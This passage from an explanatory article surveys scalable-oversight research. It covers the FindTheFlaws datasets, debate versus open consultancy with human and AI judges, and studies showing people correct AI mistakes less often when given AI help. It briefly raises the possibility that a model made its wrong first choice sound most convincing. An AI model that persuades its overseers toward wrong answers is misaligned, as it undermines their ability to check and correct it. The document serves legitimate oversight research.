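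The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 72 of these logs and had it write similar ones for 362 new questions, including the medical and Lojban questions from FindTheFlaws. GPT-4o did no better on the questions when given these logs than when asked directly. One likely reason is that the trained model only imitated research, writing out searches and web pages from memory, so the logs contained no new evidence.

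A second method did use real searches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke its own answer into factual claims, an existing fact-checking system looked up each claim on Google, and Claude then gave a final verdict. This method didn't improve on direct questioning either. The researchers published no scores for either method, so readers can't tell whether the methods made no difference or made the answers worse.

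## Use of the work and later research, 2025 to 2026

Recchia's group may still be the only one to have run experiments on the FindTheFlaws data. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no outside paper that did so. They covered the title on arXiv and the wider web, and the names CELS and GPQA Diamond Plus on arXiv, but not the names of the medical and programming sets, so they could have missed a paper that used only those. The revised version is also fairly recent. Recchia and colleagues published it on 14 March 2026 in AAAI's special track on AI alignment.

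Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the work is not well known even among people studying the same problems. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a new set of planted errors and reviewed several earlier sets, but not FindTheFlaws. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how AI help affects human raters and cited nothing by Recchia, although Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) helped fund them.

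### Debate against a fair opponent

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy. There still seems to be none. Several newer experiments come close to such a test, but each lacks either human judges or a comparison with open consultancy.

The best-known successes of debate come from an easier comparison. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal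 point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. With an open consultant that is usually right, agreeing more often would make them more accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges and found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy.

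Newer experiments with people still assign the consultant a side to argue. Rahman and colleagues found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. With debate, people reached 70.1% accuracy, while AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people and gave them unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). Among people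 who instead questioned a single copy arguing for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gained almost nine points on average.

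The bigger problem is that the judges would probably have scored far above 57.6% by accepting the answers of the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, if it had served as an open consultant. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, picked the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Carro and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because it was stronger than the judges, so it would probably have been right about as often.

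The experiment shows that debate can lead some people to give up a false belief, which matters if judges already lean toward an answer when they start. But the participants' beliefs were about the topic, not about what a trusted AI system would answer, so the experiment did not test for implicit consultancy. Participants were also more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 75% of answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all answers, though only 28% of answers were that confident.

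Debate helped AI judges less. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, while GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90%.

Elasky and colleagues did use open consultancy as the comparison, though their judges were also AI models. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or visual logic problem and argues for its solution. A second model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Open consultancy is the same procedure without the critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every solution.

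Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, though in one of the three the gain was about 7 points under a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A judge needs to do both to improve on a model that is usually right.

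According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models, so general ability could be the real cause. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals and costs less to run, which may matter more in practice. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with people as judges.

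### People who see the AI's answers

People who check AI output usually review one model's answer and decide whether to accept it, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, and most never see a debate. Separate research examines when people and AI systems together can outperform either alone, and its experiments are closer to Recchia's than most work on debate is.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared ten kinds of AI help for people checking facts. According to Shi and colleagues, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. Testing that kind of help would also be a natural next step after Study 2, where everyone in the main groups read GPT-4's conclusion before doing any research.

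Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested something like the two opposing arguments of Study 1 in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's own 37.7% by less than one question. The help raised accuracy by 17 points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5 points where it was wrong, so people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. This is another reason to be cautious about Study 1, where the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong.

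Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 416 people and 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting lies by AI models and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some people worked alone, some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, and some went through a problem that Google's Gemini had divided into parts and, on at least one dataset, mostly filled in. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

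| | Raters alone | Raters with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidates: right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks: right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet's candidates: right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini's subtasks: right overall | 62.5% | 64.5% |

People were worse at correcting the model's mistakes with either kind of help, even where overall accuracy rose. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may have contributed.

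The candidate answers from Sonnet appeared in random order, and raters could not see which was its first choice, so they cannot simply have been deferring to it. Yet when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of lies and 16% on a set of conversations. Perhaps Sonnet made its first choice sound the most convincing. If so, the participants in Study 2 might also have moved towards wrong answers even if they gave no special weight to GPT-4's conclusion.

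The result with Gemini comes closest to a success. The published figures imply that Gemini alone answered about 63.4% of items correctly, about one percentage point less than the assisted groups. The groups were right and Gemini was wrong on roughly 8.0% of all items, and the reverse was true on about 6.9%, a difference that chance could produce. The comparison is also uneven, because Gemini alone could search the web on two of the eight datasets, while the Gemini that assisted the groups had no web search. There was no open consultancy group, in which people would have read Gemini's own answer and argument.

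### What newer models do to the datasets

For the 2026 version of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all released in April and May 2025. The table shows how often the best model identified the error that experts had marked in flawed material, next to the human baseline.

| Material | Best model | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80% | 34% |
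| Python650, arguments about programs | 77% | 60% |
| Python650, right verdict but wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| CELS law | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| CELS surgery | 82% | 85% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69% | – |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87% | – |

On the medical questions, the best of the early-2025 models described in the previous version found far fewer errors; Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about 36%. Models released since May 2025 would probably do even better.

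Scores on the source questions have risen too. GPT-4 answered 39% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly when the set was first released, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 68% of a sample of 88 correctly. The people they recruited averaged 38%, where guessing would give 25%. The model still falls between non-experts and experts, as sandwiching requires, since the set contains only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for people to catch.

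Recchia and colleagues argue that the datasets remain useful even where models outperform people, because researchers can still use a weak model as the judge and compare newer protocols with older ones. Llama 3.3 70B suits that role because it was the weakest model on several tasks, and at least one other model scored clearly higher on them but short of the best score. It also predates the datasets, so it cannot have seen their annotations in training.

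One weakness in this argument is that most of the flawed solutions end in a wrong answer. A model that already knows the right answer can reject them without following the reasoning, so the match task measures the model's knowledge more than its ability to check reasoning. This shortcut doesn't work on the programming arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. These are also the hardest material in the collection for both the experts and the models.

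It is also unclear how far results from a weak AI judge apply to people, or to much stronger systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors and trains a stronger one. Copies of Claude found a method that closed 97% of the performance gap between two small models on chat tasks. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production systems, it brought no significant improvement. They tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, but a protocol that helps Llama supervise o3 could fail in the same way.

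Recchia and colleagues called for annotated errors in harder subjects, which *Tampered ML* partly provides. Ebadian and colleagues took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a flawed copy of each, typically changing about 2% of the text. A model sees both versions and must pick the sounder one, then repeats the task with the order reversed. Claude Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Models tended to choose flawed designs that looked more specific, more transparent or more conventional.

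Those scores somewhat understate the models' ability. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, and human reviewers judged only about 86% of a sample to be valid. A model that solved every valid pair and guessed on the others would score about 90%. Ebadian and colleagues checked the models' reasons as well as their verdicts, as Recchia's group had urged. When a model chose correctly in only one of the two orders, they compared its explanation with the planted flaw. The more capable models had identified the flaw in over 86% of these cases, so most of their correct choices were not lucky guesses.
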